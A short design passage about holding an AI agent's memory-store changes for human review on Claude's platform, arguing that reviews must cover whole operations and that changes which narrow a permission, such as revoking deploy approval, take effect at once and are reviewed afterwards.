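Software that holds changes for review has to hold whole operations. If it held only the new note from a merge and let the old notes be deleted, the agent would have neither. On Claude's platform, the team could restore the old text of every held entry in a dream's output store before attaching the store.

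If nobody reads a held change, the old entry stays in force. This is usually safer, but not when the change takes away a permission, such as a note that Lee may no longer approve deploys. A change that only narrows a permission should take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. Applying a mistaken one delays a deploy, whereas holding a correct one could let the wrong person approve a deploy.
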